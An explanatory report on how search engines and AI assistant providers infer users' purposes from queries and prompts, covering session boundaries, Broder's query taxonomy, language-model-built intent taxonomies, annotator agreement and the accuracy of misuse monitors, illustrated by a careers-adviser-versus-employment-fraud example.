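# Inferring what users are doing from their prompts, and where the inference fails

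## Prompts, sessions, tasks and purposes

Inferring what users are doing from their prompts means working out why they want an answer from the text they send to a search engine or an AI assistant. Search companies do this to decide which results to show first. Companies that run AI assistants do it to learn how people use their products and to find the few who use them for fraud or other harm. These companies, called providers here, can rarely ask users about their purpose, so they infer it from the text, the time it arrived and the account linked to it.

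### The units

A prompt is one message that a user sends to an AI system. For a search engine the usual word is "query". The prompt stream is the time-ordered record of the prompts a provider receives, with account and time attached. Four other units help to make sense of it:

- A session is a stretch of activity that an analyst treats as one unit: a conversation with an assistant, or queries with no long gap between them.
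- A task is the piece of work that a set of prompts serves. It may fill part of a session or run through many.
- An account is the identifier under which a provider files a user's activity.
- An actor is the person or group behind one or more accounts.

An analyst can misplace the boundaries of a prompt, session, task or purpose. A single prompt can contain three unrelated questions, and a prompt such as "make it shorter" cannot be understood without the message before it.

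Sessions are the best-studied case. Ye and Wilson gave 20 people at a British university printouts of their own web histories and asked them to mark where one session stopped and the next began (*A User Defined Taxonomy of Factors that Divide Online Information Retrieval Sessions*, 2014). The participants divided 10,000 log entries into 847 sessions. A common automatic rule, from a 1995 study by Catledge and Pitkow, starts a new session after 25.5 minutes without activity. That rule would have found only about 35% of the divisions, because more than half of the sessions were less than ten minutes from their neighbour. It would also have split some sessions, since 62 contained a break of over an hour and three of those contained a break of more than a day.

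The participants used several criteria at once. Ye and Wilson list six: topic, task, phase of the work, the people involved, the time gap and multitasking. Most of these criteria could override another. One participant allowed a gap of up to 45 minutes within a session when watching video, but only a minute or two on Facebook. Another counted three days of reading about a Schengen visa as one session. All 20 participants were between 18 and 30, so the percentages may not apply to other groups, but any fixed gap seems unlikely to suit all of these habits.

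The visa research also shows why a task needs a unit separate from the session. A provider that closes the session each night has three short records about visas instead of one record of the application. It can just as easily mistake two tasks for one. One of Ye and Wilson's participants searched for academic papers, looked at property listings for a while and went back to the papers, which makes two tasks in one stretch of activity.

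One account can combine the activity of several people. *From Devices to People* (White, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) used search logs from comScore, an analytics company whose panel members had to indicate who was at the keyboard. In these logs, 56.5% of about 1.7 million machine identifiers (labels like those a browser cookie provides) covered searches by more than one person, and the average was 2.39 people per identifier. A personal login to an assistant is probably shared less widely than a family computer was in 2012.

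A company that builds a product on someone else's model may send all its customers' prompts through one business account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a partial, optional remedy, in which the company attaches a stable, scrambled identifier for each end user, or a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, explains in *User tracking* that requests without an identifier all share one identity, so a block that one person triggers can affect every customer of the account.

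One person can open several accounts, and a group can divide its work among members who each have their own. The provider then has several partial records, which reveal less about what the person or group is doing than one complete record would.

### Topic, stated purpose and actual purpose

The topic of a prompt is what it is about. The purpose, often called "intent" in the literature, is what the user wants the answer for. When a user writes that they are a doctor and asks for the maximum dose of a drug, the topic is dosage and the stated purpose is treating a patient. The actual purpose may differ. A provider can read the topic and the stated purpose in the text but must infer the actual purpose.

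Researchers do not always distinguish the topic of a prompt from the user's purpose. Ye and Wilson define "topic" as the user's main intention. More recently, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on a chatbot platform. It uses software to group chat messages into topics, then gives a language model the keywords for each topic, six of its most typical exchanges and six random ones, and has the model name the "dominant user intent". This is a reasonable way to summarise a large log, but every message in a group gets the same label, so two people who send similar words for different reasons are recorded as having the same intent.

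Safety classifiers need to distinguish a prompt's literal content from its underlying purpose. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) instructs a model to consider the two separately, and tells it that a prompt about a sensitive subject is usually safe while one that enables harm is not. This should stop a model from treating every question about fraud as an attempt at fraud. But the instructions give the model no new facts about the user, so if a prompt fits two purposes, the answer will depend on which one the model rates as more likely.

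Users' statements about themselves are weak evidence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's assistant Claude should behave, accepts that Claude typically cannot check such claims, but says that an unverified reason can still make a harmless reading more or less likely. It also says that a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows, though this affects blame and does not make the inference more accurate.

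### A careers adviser, or a fraud

A single account might contain requests for cover letters under several names, practice answers to interview questions and advice on working remotely. These could come from a careers adviser with a dozen clients or from someone running a scheme to place false applicants in real jobs. Each prompt is a dual-use request, meaning that it can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

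OpenAI's case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes dozens of accounts that the company banned. Their users wrote résumés and cover letters for fictitious job applicants and invented referees for them. They also drafted posts to recruit real people who would host company laptops or lend their identities. The "applicants" appear to have used the model to answer interview questions and, once they seemed to have the job, to do the work and explain why they avoided video calls. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a scheme, possibly connected to North Korea, that Microsoft and Google had described, but it could not determine where the users were.

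OpenAI's second *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), from June, describes a division of labour between core operators, who tried to automate résumé writing, and apparent contractors, who filled in applications and wrote messages asking the core operators about their pay. The fraud had spread from IT jobs to healthcare and sales by August 2026, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026), so the type of job is now a weaker sign of fraud.

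What would tell the adviser from the fraud? The three kinds of request in the example would not, since both readings predict them. More useful evidence would include:

- **Work histories.** An adviser's clients have pasts that stay the same from one letter to the next, apart from emphasis. An invented applicant can acquire whatever past the job listing calls for.
- **References.** A scheme needs people to vouch for its applicants, and the same account may be writing as both.
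- **What happens after hiring.** An adviser's part is normally over once the client has the job. An account that then does the daily work of several employees, under the names on the earlier letters, is hard to explain innocently.
- **Messages between operators**, especially about payment for the use of a persona.

The third item is probably the strongest, and it arrives last. Most of the others can have innocent explanations too, since advisers do draft references for a former manager to sign, and many honest remote workers keep odd hours. Much of the case therefore depends on combining prompts from different weeks or accounts. Employers hold some of the best evidence, such as whether the applicants exist, and the provider never sees it. OpenAI kept the words "potentially" and "suspected" in its account of these schemes even after banning the users.

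### Measuring accuracy

A monitor is a system, separate from the model that answers, that reads traffic and flags suspected misuse. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 accounts like the one above, and investigators later establish the truth about each. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

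The base rate is the share of all cases that are misuse, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of misuse cases that the monitor flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misuse, 80 of 125, or 64%.

The last two are easy to confuse. The monitor has a false-positive rate of 5%, but 36% of its flags (45 of 125) fall on innocent people, not the one in twenty that the rate seems to imply. Precision also depends on the base rate, so it drops when misuse is rarer, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

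Most monitors give each case a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. The table covers only one threshold, whereas AUC (area under the curve) describes the scores themselves. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random innocent one. The 100 fraudulent and 900 innocent accounts make 90,000 pairs, and if the fraudulent account has the higher score in 81,000 of them, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. A high AUC does not guarantee good precision at the threshold the provider chooses.

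All these figures depend on the unit being counted. If a monitor wrongly flags one innocent prompt in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an innocent account that sends 1,000 prompts has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A monitor's results on prompts are therefore a poor guide to its results on accounts.

### Who makes the inference, and what an error costs

A wrong inference does the least harm in ranking search results, because the user can scroll down or type another word. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes establishing the intent behind a query as the first step. Someone who searches for "football" in Chicago will probably get results about the Chicago Bears, while someone in London will probably get the Premier League. Fox (2020), in *How Google organizes information to find what you're looking for*, explains that "pizza" could mean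 the user wants restaurants, delivery or recipes, so the page puts the likeliest reading at the top and includes the others below it.

Studies of usage can tolerate errors for a different reason. They report totals, in which scattered mistakes partly cancel out, though a consistent one would bias them. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts a sample of ChatGPT messages by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, wants the model to do something or is expressing a view. The user's actual purpose hardly matters to these totals, because a request to write a cover letter counts as "doing" whether it comes from the adviser or the fraud. The choice of messages is a larger worry. This sample leaves out business accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so OpenAI expects it to understate technical use.

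When a provider enforces its rules, its mistakes harm particular people. An adviser whom a monitor mistakes for a fraud loses a working tool and perhaps the clients' files with it. If the monitor misses a real impostor, an employer pays that person and gives them access to its systems. Some providers limit the harm from wrongly flagging someone by acting in steps. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which currently cover risky biology and chemistry, begin with a delay while the company runs further checks on a response. If OpenAI is highly confident that a violation occurred, it blocks the end user's identifier, which it says it cannot currently undo. If high-risk requests continue, the whole organisation can lose access.

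Outsiders can't easily tell how often enforcement goes wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. Reversals equal roughly 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither figure is an error rate for misuse detection, because most banned users never appeal and the bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions.

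The assistant also infers users' purposes whenever it decides whether to answer. Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, and choosing the best response to all of them. Anthropic concludes that some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse them, and that others are fine even if most users asking intend harm, because the possible harm is small. How sure a provider needs to be about a user's purpose therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be.

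A provider generally starts by choosing categories of purpose, first for search queries and then for conversations with assistants. It then divides the stream of requests into tasks, estimates how ambiguous a request is, and screens single conversations for misuse. Users can also split a project into smaller requests that don't individually reveal it (known as decomposition). To catch this, the provider may have to follow one account across many conversations, choose whether to read requests, answers or actions, and link accounts that belong to one operation. It then has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Disclosed cases of misuse are one of the few outside checks on that decision.

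## Classifying the purpose of search queries

Search companies had to infer what people wanted long before AI assistants existed, and much of the research starts from one short paper. Designers of older search systems, which covered court cases or newspaper archives, could assume that a user wanted information on a subject. Andrei Broder, in *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), argued that web users often wanted something else, and sorted their queries into three classes:

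- A navigational query is an attempt to reach a particular site. Someone who types "Greyhound Bus" probably wants the bus company's home page.
- An informational query is a search for something to read, such as "normocytic anemia".
- A transactional query is a search for a site where the user will do something further, such as shop or download a file. Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012), in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, give the example "free games".

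The classes matter because they call for different results. A navigational query usually has one right answer, while an informational query may have many. Someone with a transactional query may care most about price or speed of service, information that is usually unavailable to a general search engine.

### Asking users and reading logs

Broder did this work at AltaVista, then a major search engine, and estimated the size of each class in two ways. The first was a pop-up survey of random users between June and November 2001. About 10% responded, which gave 3,190 valid replies, and 24.5% said they already had a specific website in mind. Broder could not find a simple question to separate transactional queries from informational ones, so he asked about online shopping and downloads. The answers put transactional queries at 23.8% or more. He then read 200 queries alongside the users' descriptions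 of what they wanted and raised the estimate to 36%, which left about 39% as informational.

For the second estimate, he drew 1,000 queries at random from AltaVista's log, removed those that were sexual or not in English, and read the first 400 of the rest. He judged 20% of these to be navigational, 30% transactional and 48% informational. Later summaries often say he read 1,000 queries.

Both methods have weaknesses. People who answer pop-ups are not typical users. Under 1% of the survey's queries were sexual, compared with about 12% in the log. Someone reading a log has only a few words to go on, and Broder called the exercise "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess". In both estimates, he counted every query he had not put in the other two classes as "informational", so any navigational or transactional queries he failed to recognise inflated the informational share.

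Rose and Levinson revised the scheme in 2004, again with AltaVista queries. Hearst (2009), in *Models of the Information Seeking Process*, explains that they kept the navigational and informational classes but replaced "transactional" with "resource". This class covers things people get online for some use other than reading for information, such as knitting patterns, song lyrics and software. They also added subclasses, including one for people seeking advice. They counted a search for product information as informational, whereas Broder would have called it transactional.

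Rose and Levinson labelled three sets of about 500 queries by hand. For two sets, the labeller saw the query and the documents the engine returned. For the third, the labeller also saw what the user clicked. The share of queries assigned to each purpose hardly differed between the sets. Hearst considers this weak evidence that clicks add little, because nobody labelled the same queries both with and without the clicks.

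### Rules and clusters

Classifying queries by hand is slow, and neither of these studies described its procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it. Jansen, Booth and Spink (2008), in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, therefore wrote rules that a program could apply. Their three-level scheme divides each of Broder's classes into several subclasses, and divides some of those again.

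The team derived the rules from samples of seven logs from three search engines, according to their earlier conference poster, *Determining the User Intent of Web Search Engine Queries*. The rules use a query's words, its length and some of what the user did around it. Brenes, Gayo-Avello and Pérez-González (2009), in *Survey and evaluation of query intent detection methods*, summarise the navigational rules: the query names a company, organisation or person, contains a domain suffix such as ".com", or has fewer than three words. *User Intent behind Search Queries*, a blog post about the poster, lists signs of an informational query, such as the phrase "how to", the word "list" or a user who looks at several pages of results. The usual signs of a transactional query in this literature are words such as "download" and "buy".

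Such rules can conflict with a person's judgment of a query. The length rule alone would classify "normocytic anemia" as navigational because it has two words, but Broder chose it as an example of an informational query.

Jansen and colleagues ran their program on more than 1.5 million queries from several hundred thousand users of Dogpile, a site that combined results from other search engines. The program labelled more than 80% of the queries informational, about 10% navigational and about 10% transactional. The researchers classified 400 queries by hand, and the program's labels matched theirs on 74%. They describe the intent behind the remaining quarter as vague or multi-faceted, and recommend assigning such queries a probability for each of several classes.

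Vagueness is probably only part of the explanation, since a program can also get a clear query wrong. If the hand labels were also 80% informational, a program that called every query informational would have matched 80% of them, more than the 74% achieved here. Jansen wanted rules that could run in real time, and hoped that a more complex program would reach 90%, according to *Researchers classify Web searches* (2008), a press release from Penn State University.

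Brenes and colleagues retested the navigational rules on queries that Americans sent to Microsoft's MSN search engine in May 2006. Human editors labelled 6,624 of these queries and found that 27% were navigational. Using long lists of names, the rules picked out 53% of the navigational queries. But only 27% of the queries they picked out were navigational, no better than a random selection. The domain-suffix rule was almost never wrong, but it found just 18% of the navigational queries. Only 19% of the queries matched by people's names were navigational, perhaps because someone who types a film star's name is unlikely to have one site in mind, as Rose and Levinson had already suggested.

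Software can also group queries before anyone names the classes. *Classifying the user intent of web queries using k‐means clustering* (Kathuria, Jansen and colleagues, 2010) sorted 130,000 queries this way. The k-means method places each query in the group whose average it most resembles on a set of measured traits. The researchers judged six of the eight groups to be mainly informational, one navigational and one transactional. People still have to choose the traits and decide what each group means.

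Clicks provide better evidence for some queries. Lewandowski and colleagues found that two human judges had both called a query navigational in 81% of cases where at least 90% of its clicks went to the first result. But they used only queries with at least 100 clicks, and about 41.5% of the queries in the MSN log had no clicks.

### Why the shares differ

The table compares the published shares. It includes an earlier study by Lewandowski (2006), in which two people had to agree on the class of each query.

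| Study | Queries | Method | Informational | Navigational | Transactional or resource |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Broder, survey | 3,190 replies, AltaVista | Asking users | 39% (estimate) | 24.5% | 36% (estimate) |
| Broder, log | 400, AltaVista | Reading | 48% | 20% | 30% |
| Rose and Levinson | About 1,500, AltaVista | Reading, with results | 61–63% | 11–15% | 21–27% |
| Lewandowski (2006) | 1,500, three German engines | Reading | 45% | 40% | 15% |
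| Jansen and colleagues | Over 1.5 million, Dogpile | Rules | Over 80% | About 10% | About 10% |
| Brenes and colleagues | 6,624, MSN | Reading | 63% | 27% | 10% |
| Kathuria and colleagues | 130,000 | Clustering | Over 75% | About 12% | About 12% |

Lewandowski and colleagues provide the best test of how much the method matters, because they compared two methods on the same queries. They took queries from T-Online, a German web portal, and had both outside judges and the people who had just typed them choose one or more classes. For the same 549 queries, 35% of the users said they wanted a site they already knew, while both judges chose "navigational" for 68% and at least one did for 80%. The gap of 34 to 45 points therefore comes from the method, and it is larger than the range of navigational shares in the table.

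Part of the gap came from confusion, since some users who had typed a site's address did not say they were looking for a particular site. After the researchers removed implausible answers, the navigational share among the remaining 260 was 56% according to users and 63% according to judges. The removal itself produced some of this closer agreement, because the researchers rejected answers that did not label an obviously navigational query as navigational.

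The choice of queries can affect the results as much as the choice of who labels them. Judges labeled only 27–42% of the full set of 49,919 T-Online queries as navigational. The 549 survey queries were those that users sent, and answered questions about, during the survey's run of a little over a week. Popular queries were more likely to appear in that time, and many of them are probably names of well-known sites.

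Broder's survey and log results differ by at most nine percentage points for any class. Because the log sample had only 400 queries, chance alone could move its informational share by about five points either way.

The informational share rose from Broder's 48% to Rose and Levinson's 61–63% partly because the studies defined the class differently. In Broder's survey, 8% of users were shopping for something to buy online. If the log contained a similar share, counting those queries as informational would account for more than half of the difference. Possible causes of the rest include Rose and Levinson's later sample and their use of only the first query of each session.

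The 80% on Dogpile is harder to explain, because the method and the engine both changed. The human editors' figure of 63% for MSN suggests that the rules could have added 15 points or more, but Dogpile's users may have searched for different things. Rules can cause errors of that size. The results of Brenes and colleagues imply that their version of the rules labelled about half of the MSN queries navigational, nearly twice the share the editors found. The clustering study offers little independent support for the high informational share, since it came from an overlapping team and used similar signs of intent.

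The period and the search engine must also affect the shares. Hearst cites studies of query topics in which commerce, travel and employment rose from 13.3% of queries in 1997 to 30.4% on Dogpile in 2005, while sexual queries fell from 16.8% on AltaVista in 1997 to 3.6% on Dogpile. But these comparisons do not separate the effect of the year from that of the engine, and no two studies in the table differ only in year or only in engine. How much either affects the three classes is therefore unknown. The method alone can move a share by more than 30 points, so the published shares are poor evidence that people's reasons for searching have changed.

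### Choosing a scheme

How many classes a company needs depends on how it will use them. Two classes may be enough to decide whether to put one site at the top of the page. Lewandowski and colleagues added "commercial" and "local" to Broder's three, and a commercial label can help a search engine decide whether to show advertisements. *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) sorts requests to language models into 30 classes and merges these into sets of 20 and 10. A longer list describes requests more precisely, but leaves fewer examples of each class and more borderline cases.

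The company must also decide whether a query can have several labels. In pilot tests, Lewandowski and colleagues found queries that fitted two or all three of Broder's classes, so they allowed multiple labels. The shares then add up to more than 100%, which makes them harder to compare with other studies. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) has a model choose exactly one of four classes, Broder's three plus "commercial". *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) allows up to three labels, ranked by importance, and separately labels the form of answer the user wants.

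Assigning a probability to each possible purpose preserves more information than assigning a single label. Broder listed "national car rental" as navigational because there is a company called National, but he accepted that his examples might have other explanations. Someone might want to hire a car from any company. Suppose that 70 of 100 people who type the query want National and 30 want to compare prices. A single label counts all 100 as navigational and gives the 30 the wrong kind of result. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give the right totals, and the search engine can show both kinds of result.

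The right probabilities are hard to find. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest taking them from the votes of several judges. This is practical, but the votes measure how judges read the query. If seven out of ten judges choose one purpose, the share of searchers who had that purpose may be different.

### The result wanted and the reason for wanting it

All these classes describe the kind of result a user wants. Jansen and colleagues define intent as the type of resource a user's query expresses a desire for. Balog (2018), in *Understanding Information Needs*, explains that this kind of classification focuses less on the goal itself, which is "external". Broder's diagram of a search begins with a task, but his classes apply only to the query the task leads to.

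The careers adviser and the employment fraudster from the earlier example might both search for a résumé template to download. "Transactional" is the correct label for both queries. A more accurate classifier would not tell the two apart, because neither the query nor the label shows why the person wants the template.

Researchers still use Broder's classes when they only need to know what kind of result a user wants. *In a Few Words* (Alexander and de Vries, 2025) compared ways of assigning these classes to Bing queries, which averaged 3.25 words. One was ORCAS-I, a classifier that combines the votes of many hand-written rules. The others used Llama 3.1, a family of open language models from 2024. The table gives averages over the three classes on 1,000 queries that experts had labelled. Precision and recall are defined as they are for misuse, but are calculated separately for each class.

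| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| ORCAS-I rules | 0.865 | 0.701 |
| Larger Llama model, given definitions and keywords | 0.692 | 0.703 |
| Smaller Llama model, after training on 60,000 queries | 0.743 | 0.813 |

The trained model found more of the queries in each class but also put more queries in the wrong class. It also took almost 12 hours on a specialised chip, while the rules took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, so Alexander and de Vries preferred the rules. The model's training labels came from those same rules and included some of the rules' mistakes. Much stronger language models now exist and may well score higher, but they would still have only the three or four words in each query to work from.

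Other researchers have looked for a replacement for Broder's classes. *WildSEEK* (2026), a study of information-seeking with language models, starts from those classes but finds that no existing scheme captures the general purpose of a query. In *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*, Kilian and Elsweiler (2026) argue that existing schemes fall short because most are built from logs of isolated queries, which rarely reveal the larger task. They instead used interviews they had conducted in 2016 and 2017 with eight information-desk workers at Munich Airport, who recalled 720 requests from travellers. From these requests they built 20 main classes and 86 subclasses. Knowing the task changed how they classified a request, since "Where is ...?" can call for a location or directions.

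An outside assessor sorted 147 of the requests into the 20 main classes and largely agreed with the researchers. Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the classes are clear, but perhaps not that software could assign them from a search log, because airport staff can often see the traveller and ask what they mean, and software working from a log cannot.

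Even these classes describe the answer, though in terms of the task it serves. Kilian and Elsweiler classify a question about when a flight lands as "scheduled event completion time", whether or not the person asking is meeting someone.

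## Classifying the purpose of conversations with AI assistants

Broder's classes apply to users who want to reach a page or a resource, but users of AI assistants often want the assistant to do the work. Someone who pastes in a report and asks for a shorter version is not looking for a site, something to read or a download, so none of the three classes fits.

In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to change the user's own text, for example by editing or translating it, according to National Review. Within one conversation, a user may also ask what a legal term means, then request a letter that uses it, then ask about something unrelated, so researchers have to decide whether to label a prompt, a whole conversation or part of one.

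### Building a taxonomy with a language model

A taxonomy here is a list of categories with a definition for each. Researchers used to spend a long time reading logs to write one. Two overlapping teams, mostly Microsoft researchers, instead had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, propose the categories. Both teams studied Bing Chat, the search engine assistant that Microsoft later renamed Copilot, in *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies* (Shah, White and colleagues, 2023) and *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024).

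The first step is to draw a sample. Shah and colleagues took 1,149 English conversations from May and June 2023 and used 1,000 of them to build the taxonomy. Wan and colleagues drew 1,000 conversations a week for ten weeks. They removed personal information and discarded conversations with harmful or inappropriate content, which left 9,592.

Next, a model summarises each conversation. Wan and colleagues asked for summaries of about 20 words and told the model what they were for, such as detecting the user's intent. This instruction matters because a conversation's wording usually shows its topic but often not its purpose. When they grouped conversations by similarity of wording and had GPT-4 name the groups, the labels were fairly accurate for topic but poor for purpose.

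In TnT-LLM, GPT-4 then drafts a list of categories from 200 summaries. It checks how well the list fits the next 200, revises it, and repeats this with further batches. A final prompt checks the result. The researchers ran the process ten times and kept the list that performed best on conversations they had held back. They fixed the number of categories in advance at ten purposes and 25 topics. The purposes include content creation, translation, planning, and technical problem-solving. Another, "website navigation requests", corresponds to one of Broder's classes.

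Shah and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate three lists of categories, which two researchers merged into five categories: information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure. To test how stable these categories were, the team ran three different models ten times each on random subsets of the data. After some renaming by hand, each of the five categories appeared in at least 25 of the 30 lists. But when the team built a new list from 500 search queries and 500 chat requests, "ask for advice or recommendation" replaced problem solving. The categories depend on the data and on the instruction to produce no more than five.

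People then test the list by using it to label conversations. Two annotators working separately with Shah and colleagues' five categories agreed on only three of the first ten conversations and four of the next ten. They disagreed mainly because they speculated about why users had asked. For example, when a user asked whether Washington State has an income tax, one annotator would often label it learning, assuming the question was part of some larger study. After the researchers told the annotators to go by the evidence in the text and had GPT-4 add examples of what did not belong in each category, disagreement fell to 20%.

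In the last step, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 use the list to label about 48,000 more conversations, then trained small classifiers on those labels. For purpose, the best classifier matched the human annotators' majority label on about 66% of conversations, the same as GPT-4. Microsoft's *Semantic Telemetry* describes using the process to study how people use Copilot in Bing. Researchers still compare new methods with it, as in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026).

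### What people use assistants for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. The sample contained about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, according to a summary by Grounding Page. Writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up about 10% of all messages, and computer programming only 4.2%. The study covered consumer use, and these shares describe ChatGPT in mid-2025.

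Office workers use assistants somewhat differently. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can draw on a company's own files and emails. Their two-level taxonomy divides broad purposes, such as "content refinement", into narrower ones, such as editing text. To build it, they ran TnT-LLM on WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, and merged the result with categories that Microsoft's product managers had drawn up.

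WildChat is a convenient source because outside researchers can read it, whereas companies keep most of their logs private. But its users were not office workers using Copilot, so categories learned from it could miss work that is common in companies. The product managers' list was meant to cover that work, though it may favour the uses Microsoft had in mind when it designed the product.

For the main analysis, Counts and colleagues used 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026. They picked one prompt at random from each conversation and had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, choose a broad purpose for it and then a narrow one. The model also saw three other prompts from the same conversation as context.

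| Broad purpose | Share of prompts |
|---|---:|
| Information inquiry and content refinement | Almost 60% |
| Content generation, programming and analytical reasoning | About 20% |
| Ambiguous or other | About 8% |
| Summaries, planning and meetings | About 7% |
| Informal exchange and entertainment | Just over 2% |

Almost a quarter of all prompts were requests to edit text. In a separate sample from June to September 2025, information inquiry fell from 38% of prompts to 33%, while content refinement rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Because these are shares, people may have looked up as much information as before and edited more.

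Choosing a prompt at random avoids the bias of always using the first one, which may not be typical of the rest. This is a sensible way to estimate how a product is used, but it is less suited to finding out what a particular user is doing, since the classifier receives only four prompts from a conversation of 20. The study also suggests that one label is often too few. When the team classified whole conversations using a US Department of Labor list of work activities, it found that the user's goals included an average of 1.68 activities.

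Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, dealt with this by allowing several labels and separating topic from purpose. They started with more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people in the United States, who were paid to share their ChatGPT and Gemini histories from July to October 2025. They split sessions of more than ten prompts at the points where consecutive prompts stopped sharing uncommon words, and treated each part as a conversation. They selected about 43,100 conversations on finance and 41,500 on health.

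Each conversation received one set of labels for content, such as tax or insurance, and another for the user's purpose. The nine purposes include simple retrieval, learning, comparison, planning and creation. If a user asks what a pension is and then asks the assistant to compare two pension plans, the conversation can be labelled as both learning and comparison. Many other lists mix content and purpose. *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* includes "relationship", "health_medical_info" and "summarization" among its 30 categories, so a request to summarise a medical article fits one category by topic and another by task.

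Wang and colleagues assigned the purposes with two classifiers, one for finance and one for health. They trained both on conversations labelled by four researchers, and added synthetic examples of the rarer purposes. They report a macro-F1 of 0.72 for finance and 0.70 for health. F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages that score over the categories, counting rare ones as much as common ones. The reported scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same held-back conversations to set the classifiers' thresholds and to test them.

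### The careers adviser under two schemes

The account from the earlier example could belong to a careers adviser or a fraudster. The table labels the account's three kinds of request using OpenAI's scheme (asking, doing and expressing) and Wan and colleagues' scheme. The labels follow each scheme's published definitions. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which reused the classifiers from OpenAI's scheme, gives the definitions for that scheme.

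| Request | OpenAI's scheme | Wan and colleagues: purpose | Wan and colleagues: topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a cover letter | Doing | Content creation | Job and career advice |
| Write practice interview answers | Doing | Content creation | Job and career advice |
| Advise on working remotely | Asking | General advice seeking | Job and career advice |

These labels are reasonable. Another study called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covered users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also found that résumé drafting fell mostly under "doing". But the adviser and the fraud have the same labels throughout the table.

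OpenAI's three classes don't record the subject, so a cover letter and code both count as "doing". A second OpenAI classifier labels messages as likely or unlikely to be part of someone's work. That doesn't help here, because writing the letters is work for both people.

Wan and colleagues' scheme does record the subject, so an analyst could use it to find accounts with unusually many requests about jobs. Most of those accounts would presumably belong to advisers, recruiters and people looking hard for work. If all three requests came in one conversation, its main label would probably be "content creation", and the question about remote work would not be recorded.

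Neither scheme records whose name is on a letter, or whether that person's work history changes between letters. These details could distinguish the adviser from the fraudster, but replacing the text with a label discards them. A category for writing on someone else's behalf would be easy to add, but it would include both people.

### What agreement figures show

Shah et al. and Wan et al. both compared the model's labels with the majority choice of several people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

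| Labels | Conversations | Between two people | Between GPT-4 and the majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shah and colleagues, purpose | 124 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Wan and colleagues, purpose | 400 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Wan and colleagues, topic | 400 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Shah and colleagues' figure of 0.72 may be too high. Their table of how often GPT-4 and the human majority chose each pair of labels gives a kappa of about 0.66.

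People agreed less about purpose than about topic, even though they had only ten purposes to choose from, compared with 25 topics. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the extra reasoning that judging purpose requires. Agreement would also be lower if the text contained less evidence about purpose than about topic.

Wan and colleagues point out that GPT-4 agreed with the majority more than people agreed with one another. This is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds, because a majority vote removes some of the individual annotators' mistakes and so is easier to match than another single annotator. A fairer test would compare how often GPT-4 and one additional person each agree with the same majority.

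The larger problem is that all these people were reading the same text, so if it gives a misleading impression of what the user wanted, they can agree and all be wrong. This seems to have happened with the T-Online search queries, which judges called navigational far more often than the users did.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth, because they could not ask the users, but they preferred GPT-4's labels to the human ones in the cases they examined. Of the 42 conversations that people labelled as learning, GPT-4 labelled 12 as information retrieval, and the researchers thought it was right not to guess what the users would do with the information. GPT-4's labels were also consistent, with a kappa of 0.85 across five runs on the same data, but this doesn't show that they were correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake. The instruction to go by the text greatly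 improved agreement between the annotators, but it also changed their question from why the user wanted the information to what kind of request the user had made. The kind of request is easier to agree on, but it is weaker evidence of purpose as this report uses the word.

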